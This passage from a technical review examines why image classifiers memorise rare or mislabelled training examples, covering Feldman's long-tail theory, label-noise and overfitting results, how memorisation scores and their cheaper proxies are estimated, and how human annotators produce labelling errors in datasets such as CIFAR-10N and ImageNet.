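
### Which wrong labels cost most

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, uses Feldman's model to study examples that appear more than once. An example that appears *l* times receives *l* labels, each with an independent chance of being wrong. Liu assumes that a network that memorises these labels predicts each class as often as it occurs among them, so if two of five labels are wrong, the network is wrong on that example 40% of the time.

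The harm from fitting a possibly wrong label is the point's expected frequency multiplied by the share of its labels that are wrong. Liu proves a lower bound on this harm that grows roughly with the square of *l*/*n*, multiplied by the share of the data in subpopulations of about that size. A given noise rate therefore does the most harm in frequent subpopulations.

The difference is much smaller when we count individual wrong labels, because each one in a large subpopulation affects only a small share of the predictions. In the Zipf example, a wrong label on a singleton adds about 0.47/*n* to the expected error, and one in a very common subpopulation adds about 1/*n*. With a 9% noise rate, wrong labels add about 4.2 percentage points of test error if they are all on singletons, and about 7.5 points if they are spread evenly. So wrong labels in the tail add less test error, as Feldman's argument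 requires, but the reduction is only a little under half.

Liu then asks which errors an algorithm can correct. One standard method, loss correction, uses known error rates to adjust the training loss so that on average it equals the loss on the true labels. With two classes, this pushes the network towards whichever label is in the majority for that point. It beats memorising the noisy labels if the majority is right, which has a probability of at least

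1 − exp(−2*l*(½ − *e*)²),

where *e* is the chance that a label is wrong. At a 20% noise rate, a majority of the labels is wrong about 10% of the time for a point with three labels, but only about 0.04% of the time for a point with 25. At a 40% noise rate the figures are 35% and 15%.

With a single label, there is no majority to correct an error, and loss correction returns the observed label. Liu finds a similar problem with peer loss, a method that doesn't need to know the error rates. Peer loss pushes the network towards confident predictions, which have a substantial chance of being wrong for rare examples. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a mixture of the observed label and an equal chance for every class, is safer for rare examples because its target never puts all the probability on one label.

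Wrong labels therefore do more damage on frequent examples than on rare ones, but they are also easier to correct there. On rare examples, the training labels alone are often not enough to correct them. Liu adds that rare examples may have higher noise rates because people find them harder to recognise, which would put more of the errors where they are hardest to correct.

The optimistic half of this result depends on the errors being independent. If annotators consistently label older-looking sports cars "classic car", the majority label is wrong, and more data only makes the network more confident in the mistake.

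### Benign overfitting

On a rival account, fitting wrong labels needs no justification because it does no harm. When overfitting is benign, a method learns the true pattern across the whole range of inputs and fits each wrong label only in a tiny region around its training example.

Nikolaou proves that the look-up-table method described earlier is benign if the inputs contain enough irrelevant detail that a new input almost never repeats a training input.

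Feldman's objection, that such results give no reason to interpolate, applies here too: deleting the table would leave the method's test accuracy almost unchanged.

He also rejects the suggestion that interpolation is a by-product of easier optimisation. Some theory predicts that gradient-based training converges faster when one model can fit every example, but in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, interpolation made little difference to training speed. Nearest-neighbour methods and boosting also tend to interpolate, though they don't use this kind of training.

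### When linear regression has to fit the noise

Cheng and colleagues answer part of Feldman's objection with a problem that requires close fitting even though it has no rare subpopulations. They study linear regression with more weights than training examples, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². They ask how low the prediction error can go if the training error must stay above a given level.

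When the noise is small, the best possible prediction error requires a training error of no more than about

σ⁴ / (σ² + 1 − 1/γ),

where γ is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs and a true signal with variance 1. If there are twice as many weights as examples and the noise variance is 0.01, the limit is about 0.0002. A model that knew the true weights would have a training error of 0.01, so the best estimator has to fit the data about 50 times more closely than the truth does. Above the limit, the excess prediction error eventually grows at least in proportion to the training error.

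The reason resembles Feldman's. With so little data for each weight, fitting the signal in an output helps more than ignoring its noise would. Fitting closely also becomes less necessary as the noise grows relative to the signal, much as not fitting a label does less harm when the margin is smaller.

However, the best estimator here is ridge regression, which penalises large weights and leaves a small training error instead of interpolating exactly. In the same example, the simplest interpolating solution is nearly optimal, adding about 0.0004 to a prediction error of roughly 0.5. Cheng and colleagues also define memorisation as low training error, whereas Feldman's definition depends on what happens when one example is left out.

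### Fitting noise is not free

The stronger claim, that fitting noise does no harm, seems to be false for ordinary networks. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained image networks to tell the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, with random errors in the training labels. In networks that fitted every label, the test error added by this noise levelled off above zero as the training set grew, a pattern called tempered overfitting. In their classification experiments, each extra percentage point of wrong labels eventually added about one point of test error.

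When the researchers instead stopped training at the best moment, before the networks had fitted the noise, test error on photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero as the data grew, even with many wrong labels. This fits Feldman's account of mislabelled examples with many correct neighbours.

Most proofs of benign overfitting avoid this outcome by assuming that inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10 has far fewer. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that theory on neural networks mostly makes the same assumption, and argues that data of fixed dimension are often more realistic.

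Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved a version of the one-for-one pattern for deep networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. They considered the smallest network that fits every label and a network picked at random from all those that fit every label. A simpler network generates the true labels, and each is then flipped with the same probability ε. With enough data, both kinds of network have an error of about 2ε(1 − ε) on new labels with the same noise, or about ε on correct labels. For 9% noise, these errors are about 16.4% and 9%.

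Harel and colleagues can prove only an upper limit on the error when the noise depends on the input, as it would if atypical images were mislabelled more often. For 9% noise, the limit is an error of about 26% on noisy labels. The theory therefore doesn't establish how much harm realistic labelling errors do.

Because of these losses, Feldman's assumption about where errors fall matters more than the tail arithmetic alone suggests. Suppose an algorithm in the Zipf example can either fit everything, or guess on singletons and recover the true label of every other subpopulation it has seen. With 9% noise spread evenly, fitting everything loses about 6.8 percentage points on the more common subpopulations, which is more than the 3.3 or 6.5 points it gains on singletons. If all the errors are on singletons, that loss disappears, and with ten classes fitting everything is 3.0 points better. With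 3% noise, fitting everything is better wherever the errors fall.

### Memorising images instead of errors

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, try to bring the two accounts together. Earlier theory of small networks represented each image as a feature shared by its class plus random detail of its own. It predicted that memorising the detail becomes harmful once there is too much of it relative to the shared feature. Xu and Chen point out that harmful overfitting should then be common in long-tailed data, yet it is rare in practice.

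They explain this by allowing the detail to have a different statistical structure in each class, so that two images of the same class tend to resemble each other even in parts unrelated to the shared feature. They prove that a two-layer network trained to a low loss can classify new images well under either of two conditions. The first is that the shared feature is strong enough relative to the detail. The second applies only to images with unusually strong detail, and requires this detail to be more closely related to the detail of its own class than to that of other classes. If both conditions fail badly enough, the error stays above a fixed level.

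The second condition gives memorisation a use that earlier analyses of this kind missed. It also depends on relative class sizes. Adding images to one class can make atypical images in another harder to classify, because the details the network has memorised from the larger class start to dominate.

The result gives Feldman limited support. Xu and Chen count an image as long-tailed if its detail strongly activates the trained network's neurons for its class, but such an image may not come from a rare subpopulation. Their proof also requires inputs with more dimensions than there are training examples, as does most work on benign overfitting. The noise in their model is in the images and every label is correct, so the benefit they prove comes from memorising unusual images with the right labels.

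## How memorisation is measured

Feldman's theory concerns labels that a network gets right only because it trained on them. To test the theory on real photographs, researchers first have to find those labels, and their main tool is the memorisation score. For example *i* in a training set *S*, with image *xᵢ* and label *yᵢ*, the score is

mem(*i*) = P(a network trained on *S* predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*) − P(a network trained on *S* without example *i* predicts *yᵢ* for *xᵢ*).

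The two terms are the inclusion probability and the exclusion probability. They are probabilities because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, so two networks trained on the same data can disagree about an image. A score can be negative, but scores typically lie between 0 and 1 because training on an example rarely makes a network less likely to predict its label.

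### Why leaving out one example at a time is too expensive

Repeated training on the full dataset gives the inclusion probability of every example at once. The exclusion probabilities require far more training runs, because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it. Estimating one exclusion probability with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so a dataset of *n* examples needs about *n*/σ².

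At σ = 0.1, 50,000 images require 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang trained their CIFAR-100 networks for 160 passes through the data at about 90 seconds per pass, so each run took four hours on one graphics processor. Five million runs would take about 2,300 years on that processor.

### The subsampling estimator

Feldman and Zhang avoid this cost by leaving out many examples at a time:

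1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it from scratch.
2. Repeat with a new random 70% each time. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits).
3. For each example, take the networks whose subset contained it, and find the share that predict its label. This estimates the inclusion probability.
4. Do the same for the networks whose subset left it out. This estimates the exclusion probability. Subtract it from the first share.

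Every network counts towards the score of every example, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

Suppose a CIFAR-100-sized dataset contains a single photograph of an owl from below, labelled "bird", and 4,000 networks are each trained on a subset of the data. About 2,800 of them will have trained on the photograph. If 2,772 of those predict "bird", the inclusion probability is 0.99. If 300 of the other 1,200 also predict "bird", the exclusion probability is 0.25, and the score is the difference, 0.74. For an ordinary side view of a horse labelled "horse", all 2,800 networks that trained on it and 1,188 of the other 1,200 might predict "horse", which gives a score of 0.01.

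Feldman and Zhang prove that, with *t* networks, the average squared error of each estimate is at most

1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*) + e^(−*pt*/16)/2,

where *p* is the smaller of the share of examples in each subset and the share left out, here 0.3. The first two terms shrink as more networks contribute to each probability. The last covers the small chance that too few subsets contain the example, or too few leave it out. For 4,000 networks, the bound allows a typical error of about 0.035, and for 2,000 about 0.049. It is a cautious bound. If we treat the two probabilities as ordinary sample proportions, the standard error with 4,000 networks is at most 0.017.

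However, the bound applies to the score an example would have in a random 70% of the data, which may differ from its score in the full dataset. A larger subset would reduce this difference, but fewer networks would leave out any given example, so Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

The difference matters most for very small groups. Suppose the data contain two nearly identical photographs of owls from below and nothing else like them. If we remove one from the full dataset, the network can still learn the label from the other, so both have a true score near 0. With 70% subsets, a network trained without one photograph is also trained without the other about 30% of the time. If it always fails in those cases and succeeds otherwise, its probability of classifying an excluded photograph correctly is 0.7, and the estimated score is 0.3. For three such photographs, the estimate would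 be 0.09. Feldman and Zhang use thresholds of 0.25 and 0.3, so some of the images they count as memorised may not be singletons.

In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) checked the estimator against true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. The correlation was 0.76 and the rank correlation 0.71. They trained only one network without each image, which makes the leave-one-out scores very noisy, and they used a version of the estimator that needed less compute, with 250 networks and 50% subsets. The estimator therefore probably agrees with the true scores more closely than these figures suggest, but the experiment is too small to tell how much more closely.

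### What Feldman and Zhang found

Memorisation was common. About 32% of ImageNet training images had scores of 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 (36%) scored above 0.25. It was much rarer in MNIST, where the images vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

When Feldman and Zhang removed the ImageNet images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points. They suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy, so removing them has little effect on accuracy.

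The difference of 0.8 points is small, but there are two reasons to expect that. Removing a random 32% of ImageNet also removes about a third of the memorised images. And some memorised images are mislabelled or outliers, so removing them should leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Still, the experiment doesn't show how the memorised images helped. Feldman's theory requires that an unusual photograph help with a few similar photographs, but such a photograph might instead improve what the network learns about the class as a whole.

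To test this, they measured the influence of individual training images on individual test images. Influence is the probability that a network classifies the test image correctly when the training image was in the network's training subset, minus the probability when it was not. They estimated it from the networks they had already trained. They then looked for same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

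| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one influential training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

These pairs are direct evidence for coupling, the link between fitting a rare training image and classifying similar new images correctly. Most of the test images also depended on just one training image each. Under Feldman's theory, an algorithm cannot distinguish useful examples from useless ones in this case.

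CIFAR-100 has about 5 million same-class pairs of training and test images, so some could pass the threshold by chance. Feldman and Zhang therefore ran the selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other.

They then removed every CIFAR-100 training image in a high-influence pair, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images had therefore improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images they resembled. This supports Feldman's account much more strongly than the comparison with random removal does.

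Part of the benefit comes from how the datasets were collected. Feldman and Zhang looked at the pairs and found that those with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Memorising these images raises the benchmark score but would do little for accuracy on photographs from elsewhere. However, more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and these mostly showed similar subjects in unrelated photographs.

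They also inspected the images and found that those with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman's theory predicts this mixture, but they did not count how many images were of each sort, so the inspection does not show how often atypical images have wrong labels.

The scores did not depend much on the network's architecture. Largely the same CIFAR-100 images scored high with four different architectures, though the scores differed more between architectures that differed more in accuracy.

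Retraining only the last layer misses almost all memorisation. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its other layers fixed, and trained a new last layer on each 70% subset. This was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The fixed layers had already learned from every label, including those missing from each subset, and had grouped the memorised images with others in their class. Most memorisation therefore happens before the last layer, and a valid exclusion probability requires retraining the whole network.

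### What a score can and cannot show

A memorisation score applies to an image and its label together, so changing the label changes the score, however typical the image is. The invented figures below show how the score can vary across combinations of image and label.

| Image and label | Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary horse, "horse" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
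| Owl from below, "bird" | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary horse, "deer" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Owl from below, "aeroplane" | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Older-looking sports car, "classic car", with the same error on many similar cars | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary horse, "deer", in a network too small to fit it | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The highest score here belongs to a typical photograph of a horse labelled "deer", because a network would almost never give it that label without training on it. The owl labelled "aeroplane" scores much lower, because a network trained without images of owls from below often classifies it as an aeroplane anyway. A wrong label can therefore score higher on a typical image than on an atypical one. This makes it difficult to use memorisation scores to test whether mislabelled images are atypical, because a high score may come from the label alone.

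A low score is also ambiguous. The sports car and the last horse both have wrong labels and both score 0.10 or less, but for opposite reasons. The network learns the sports car's wrong label from similar cars, whereas it never fits the horse's. The two probabilities distinguish these cases.

If a network fits every label, the inclusion probability is 1 and the score is 1 minus the exclusion probability. The score then measures how hard the label is to predict from the rest of the data. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that it measures generalisation, or how unusual an example is, more than memorisation. They point out that two very similar images, unlike anything else in the dataset, would not get high scores even if the network had memorised both.

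The memorisation score is almost unrelated to the measure that uses random tags. Noisy estimates of the random-tag measure don't explain this, since repeated estimates for the same images had a correlation of about 0.9. The memorisation score is the relevant measure for Feldman's theory, because the theory is about labels that the rest of the data can't predict.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently developed a closely related measure, the consistency score, in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. An example's consistency score is the expected accuracy on that example of networks trained without it. For a single subset size, this is the exclusion probability, so if the networks interpolate their training data, an example's memorisation score is 1 minus its consistency score.

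Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of several subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and averaged the results to score each example. Networks can easily predict a typical example after training on a tenth of the data, but may need most of the dataset to predict an unusual one. The lowest-scoring examples were again a mixture of mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical images. Rankings from different convolutional networks were similar, with correlations above 0.91.

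The consistency score does not use the inclusion probability, so it cannot show whether a network fitted the label. The horse labelled "deer" would score 0.01 whether the network memorises it or is too small to do so.

### Cheaper proxies

Both scores require thousands of training runs, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one. The most successful are based on how the network behaves during training. Networks tend to fit labels that follow a common pattern before they fit exceptions, so an image that takes a long time to learn is more likely to have a high memorisation score.

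Jiang and colleagues found that measures of learning speed had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. Measures based on raw pixel distance between images had a correlation of at most 0.15, which suggests that similarity depends on what the network has learned to detect. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 for a measure that tracks, throughout training, whether the network classifies an example correctly.

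For each image, Kozal and colleagues recorded the training step after which the network never got it wrong. This step's rank correlation with the subsampling estimator was 0.83, but in their smaller test it matched true leave-one-out scores much less closely than the estimator did.

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use an example's cumulative loss:

cumulative loss = (1/*T*) × (sum of the example's loss at the end of each of the *T* passes through the data).

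It takes about 10,000 times less computation than the subsampling estimator, because ordinary training already computes the losses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses it in place of the full score. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar and colleagues similarly use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image.

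Other proxies examine the finished network. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss bends when the image changes slightly. Their results agreed well with Feldman and Zhang's published scores and took about a thousandth of the computation. Images with high curvature were long-tailed, mislabelled or conflicting. Some were duplicates that appeared in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet under two different labels.

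Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, show why a high correlation with published memorisation scores may not be enough. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 until it fitted every label, then compared several measures with those scores. Their own measure is a ratio comparing how well an image's class covers the image's position in the network's output space with how well the whole dataset does. A low ratio suggests a memorised image. Their table gives only the size of each correlation, not whether it is positive or negative.

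| Measure | Rank correlation with the memorisation score | Share found of the 500 most memorised images |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.51 | 3.8% |
| Gap between the network's outputs for the given label and its closest rival | 0.66 | 3.6% |
| Uncertainty of the prediction (entropy) | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| Magnitude potential ratio, best setting | 0.76 | 17.6% |

Choosing 500 images at random would find about 1% of the 500 most memorised. All four measures did better than chance, but even the best missed more than 80% of those images. Once a network has fitted every label, the final losses are all small, so they are a poor guide to which labels were hard to learn. The test is harsh, because many images score close to 1 and chance partly decides which of them make the top 500. Even so, these measures are more reliable for describing broad trends than for identifying individual memorised images.

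Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) compared memorisation scores with two proxies in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* On CIFAR-100, the scores cluster near 0 and near 1. One proxy, the average probability that a network gives to an image's label during training, correlates well with the scores, but its distribution has only one peak. They found a similar mismatch for the other, prediction depth, which is the layer from which a network's internal predictions stop changing. Neither proxy reproduced how memorisation scores change as networks get larger.

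*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea of comparing training with and without an example from classification to image generation. It defines memorisation by how much less likely a model would be to generate a training image if that image had been left out of training. These models train without labels, so the definition covers memorisation of the image itself.

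### Larger networks

Larger networks can fit more labels, which raises the inclusion probability, but they also predict unseen images better, which raises the exclusion probability. Whether the average memorisation score rises or falls with network size depends on which probability rises faster.

Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, training each size on 400 random subsets containing 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to a network of 20 layers (ResNet-20) and then fell slightly. At that depth, the networks already fitted almost every label in their subsets, so deeper networks could hardly raise the inclusion probability, but they continued to raise the exclusion probability. On ImageNet, even the largest network did not fit every label, and the average score kept rising with size.

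The average score should be close to the generalisation gap, because the average inclusion probability is the training accuracy and the average exclusion probability is roughly the accuracy on new images. Lukasik and colleagues' results for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 show a similar rise and fall:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
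| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 points |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 points |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 points |

The gap peaks at a greater depth than the average score does, probably because a small network can fit 70% of the data more easily than all of it. ResNet-8 fails to fit a third of the training labels, so a low score from a network this small often means the network never learned the label.

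As the networks grew, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1, which the averages don't show. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring any change below a chosen threshold.

| Change in score as the network gets deeper | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24% | 40% |
| Rises | 18% | 30% |
| Falls | 15% | 11% |
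| Rises, then falls | 32% | 19% |
| Other | 12% | 2% |

These shares are approximate. With 400 networks, a score can have a standard error of up to about 0.055, so a change of 0.05 may be noise. The paper's abstract describes falling scores as the most common pattern, but in these counts scores fall steadily for only 11–15% of images.

The images with constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network needed to memorise. Those whose scores fell, or rose and then fell, seemed to be difficult but correctly labelled. A small network has to memorise such an image, but a larger one can often predict its label from the rest of the data. Lukasik and colleagues point out that high scores from a single network therefore do not identify a fixed long tail in the dataset.

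Images with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabelled. One, labelled "sunflower", also showed a bee. A larger network that recognises images better is less likely to predict an image's wrong label if it has not trained on that image. For the horse labelled "deer", the exclusion probability might fall from 0.10 in a medium-sized network to 0.01 in a large one, while the inclusion probability rises from 0.80 to 1.00, which would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.99. However, Lukasik and colleagues judged by eye which labels were wrong, so the pattern still needs checking against independent labels.

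Kozal and colleagues also found lower scores in deeper networks on CIFAR-100, but the comparison is less reliable because their two deepest networks overfitted. Making a network wider had little effect on the average score after a certain point, but it increased the number of very high scores.

Memorisation scores also rose with the number of classes. Kozal and colleagues trained networks on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared scores for images in the first ten. The scores were higher when there were more classes, even though the number of images per class stayed the same. They suggest that a network of fixed size has to learn more general features when there are more classes, so it must memorise more of the specific cases. A simpler explanation may also contribute. More classes give a network more ways to get an unseen image wrong, which lowers the exclusion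 probability and so raises the score.

They argue that the number of classes matters more than the amount of data, because the average score was above 0.4 with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 but below 0.2 with half of CIFAR-10. Both training sets had 25,000 images, but the CIFAR-10 set had 2,500 per class and the CIFAR-100 set had 500, so the difference may partly reflect how many similar images the network had to learn from.

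Lukasik and colleagues also found that distillation can reduce memorisation while improving test accuracy. In distillation, a small network learns from the probabilities that a larger one gives to each class, instead of from the labels alone. When ResNet-32 learned from ResNet-110, its training accuracy fell from 98% to 95%, but its test accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. Of the images whose memorisation scores were reduced, 97% came from the group whose scores rise with network size, which contains many of the ambiguous and mislabelled images.

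This does not necessarily contradict Feldman's claim that accurate prediction requires memorisation. The small network mostly stopped memorising images with doubtful labels, and under his theory that can be harmless or helpful. It also learned from a large network that had fitted nearly every label, so it may have indirectly gained some of the benefit of memorising rare images.

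## Which images people mislabel

Feldman assumes that labelling errors fall mainly on atypical images. But annotators mislabel images for several reasons, and only some of these should affect atypical images more than typical ones.

### How labelling errors arise

Annotators may mislabel an image because they don't recognise the object. If the object is an odd member of a familiar class, the mislabelled image is atypical, as Feldman assumes. But annotators can be unfamiliar with a whole class, and then they mislabel its typical members too. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, so even an ordinary photograph of a sidewinder is easy to mislabel this way. Feldman's argument is about images that are rare in the dataset, which are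 not always the ones annotators find unfamiliar.

An image may also fit more than one class. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that a third of them had more than one valid label. An annotator who has to pick a single label may not pick the official one. These images can be typical of their classes. For example, a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a phone on it is a typical setting for all three.

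Poor image quality hides the features that annotators need. This should produce more errors on atypical images only if poor quality is itself unusual in the dataset, or if it makes unusual views especially hard to read. Every CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so low resolution is normal there. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) studied Pascal VOC, where annotators draw boxes around objects. Most of the errors were objects with no box, and larger objects had far fewer errors. Small background objects are common in photographs, so being small does not make an object atypical.

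Careless clicks can happen on any image, so they produce close to uniform noise. Annotators in a hurry, however, probably make more mistakes on images that need a second look.

Finally, the label set or the instructions may cause errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, point out that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot" and two called "crane". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, found copies of the same image under different labels, apparently because the dataset's builders had looked for duplicates only within each class. These faults affect typical images as much as atypical ones, but vague instructions may cause more errors among atypical images. Volkov and colleagues had to keep revising their guidelines to settle questions such as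 whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

### Rare images and ambiguous images

An ambiguous image is one that people could reasonably label in more than one way, whereas a rare image has few others like it in the dataset. The two are easy to confuse because both kinds of image are hard for a network.

A common kind of image can be ambiguous. In CIFAR-100, many pictures labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that annotators tended to choose "man" instead. Even a rare image can be clear, such as Northcutt and colleagues' example of a photograph labelled "airplane" that was taken from inside the cockpit, looking out at the runway. Their software flagged the label as a probable error, but people who checked it confirmed it was right.

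Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Human Understanding for Identifying and Characterizing Image Atypicality*, asked people directly which images are atypical. They took 23 classes from a large public collection and used an algorithm to pick out 10,000 images likely to be unusual. Annotators compared each image with similar images and with others from its class, then rated how typical it was. They judged 1,925 of the images to be atypical. The researchers then recorded the reasons for a random sample of 220 of these, often giving several reasons for one image:

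| Reason for judging the image atypical | Share of atypical images |
|---|---|
| Unusual setting for the object | 60% |
| Different medium from other images in the class | 36% |
| Setting more like that of another class | 29% |
| Unusual shape or other attribute | 29% |
| Object mostly hidden | 21% |
| Most prominent object belongs to another class | 18% |
| Unusual viewpoint | 15% |
| Object out of focus | 10% |
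| Blurred image | 5% |
| Image too dark | 3% |

The most common reasons an image was atypical would not usually stop a person from recognising the object. For example, a muffin served in a glass is still easy to recognise. Labelling errors are more likely when the object is partly hidden or something else dominates the image, but each of these reasons applied to only about a fifth of the atypical images. Poor image quality was rarely the reason. These shares may partly reflect the algorithm that chose the images, which looked for unusual combinations of objects.

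Networks also classified these images less accurately. One that the researchers had trained further on the same collection classified 64% of the typical images correctly and 43% of the atypical ones. What people judge atypical therefore seems to overlap with what is unusual for a network, which is how Feldman's theory defines a subpopulation. Before rating each image, the annotators also had to say whether its label was correct. Comparing those two answers across many images would directly test whether atypical images are mislabelled more often.

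### CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N

The builders of the original CIFAR datasets searched the web for each class name and paid students to reject images that did not match, so the students were checking a label they had been given. Wei and colleagues instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose a label for each training image. They treated the original labels as the true ones.

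For CIFAR-10N, 747 workers labelled 50,000 images, with three different workers labelling each image. Each task paid three cents for labelling ten images within two minutes, and workers who completed many tasks received a bonus. The researchers rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not reject anyone for being inaccurate.

Only one worker labelled each image in CIFAR-100N, as Wei and colleagues state, though later papers describe this differently. In a pilot study, they had found that combining three workers' labels reduced errors less for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. Workers chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with an example picture for each class.

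| Label set | How the researchers chose the label | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | One worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1%, 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | Majority vote, or a random choice if all three differ | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | A wrong answer, if any of the three is wrong | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, 20 groups | One worker's answer | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, 100 classes | One worker's answer | 40.2% |

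The Worst set is artificial because the researchers needed the true labels to build it. The CIFAR-100N rate somewhat overstates how often people make mistakes, since "man" is a reasonable label for a photo of a man holding a flatfish.

Some of the CIFAR-100N errors clearly fall on typical images. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one wrong class more often than the right one. They must therefore have mislabelled more than half of the images in each of these classes, too many for the errors to be confined to atypical images.

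### Do annotators go wrong on the same images?

If the errors come from the images, different annotators should make mistakes on the same ones. The published CIFAR-10N figures allow a rough check, because the majority vote of three workers can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, at least two workers would be wrong on about 8.3% of images. The majority vote is wrong on 9.0%, so workers share mistakes only a little more often than they would by chance.

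Groups of workers differed widely around that average. Wei and colleagues randomly divided the images into ten batches, so any large difference between batches must come from the people who labelled them.

| Batch | Average error of one worker | Error of the vote | Highest vote error if mistakes were independent and evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors (batch 5) | 13.3% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
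| Most errors (batch 3) | 25.1% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| All ten | 17.7% | 9.0% | 8.3% |

In the CIFAR-10N batch with the fewest errors, workers made the same mistakes much more often than expected by chance, so some images, or at least some classes, misled people. In the batch with the most errors, the mistakes look like random clicking, and Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted low-quality answers. The dataset therefore seems to contain both errors that depend on the image and random errors.

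More careful annotation removes most of the errors. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, collected with no time limit and without people who did badly on easy images. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, put the error rate of individual CIFAR-10H labels at about 4.8%, compared with 17.7% in CIFAR-10N. According to Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the most common human label differs from the official one for only 0.8% of the images. Very few CIFAR-10 images mislead most people, so working conditions probably account for most of the errors in CIFAR-10N, though those conditions may still cause more mistakes on difficult images than on easy ones.

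### Separating the image from the annotator

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a statistical framework for separating these sources of error. They adapt a model from survey research and psychological testing, in which the error that annotator *i* makes on item *j* on occasion *t* is

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

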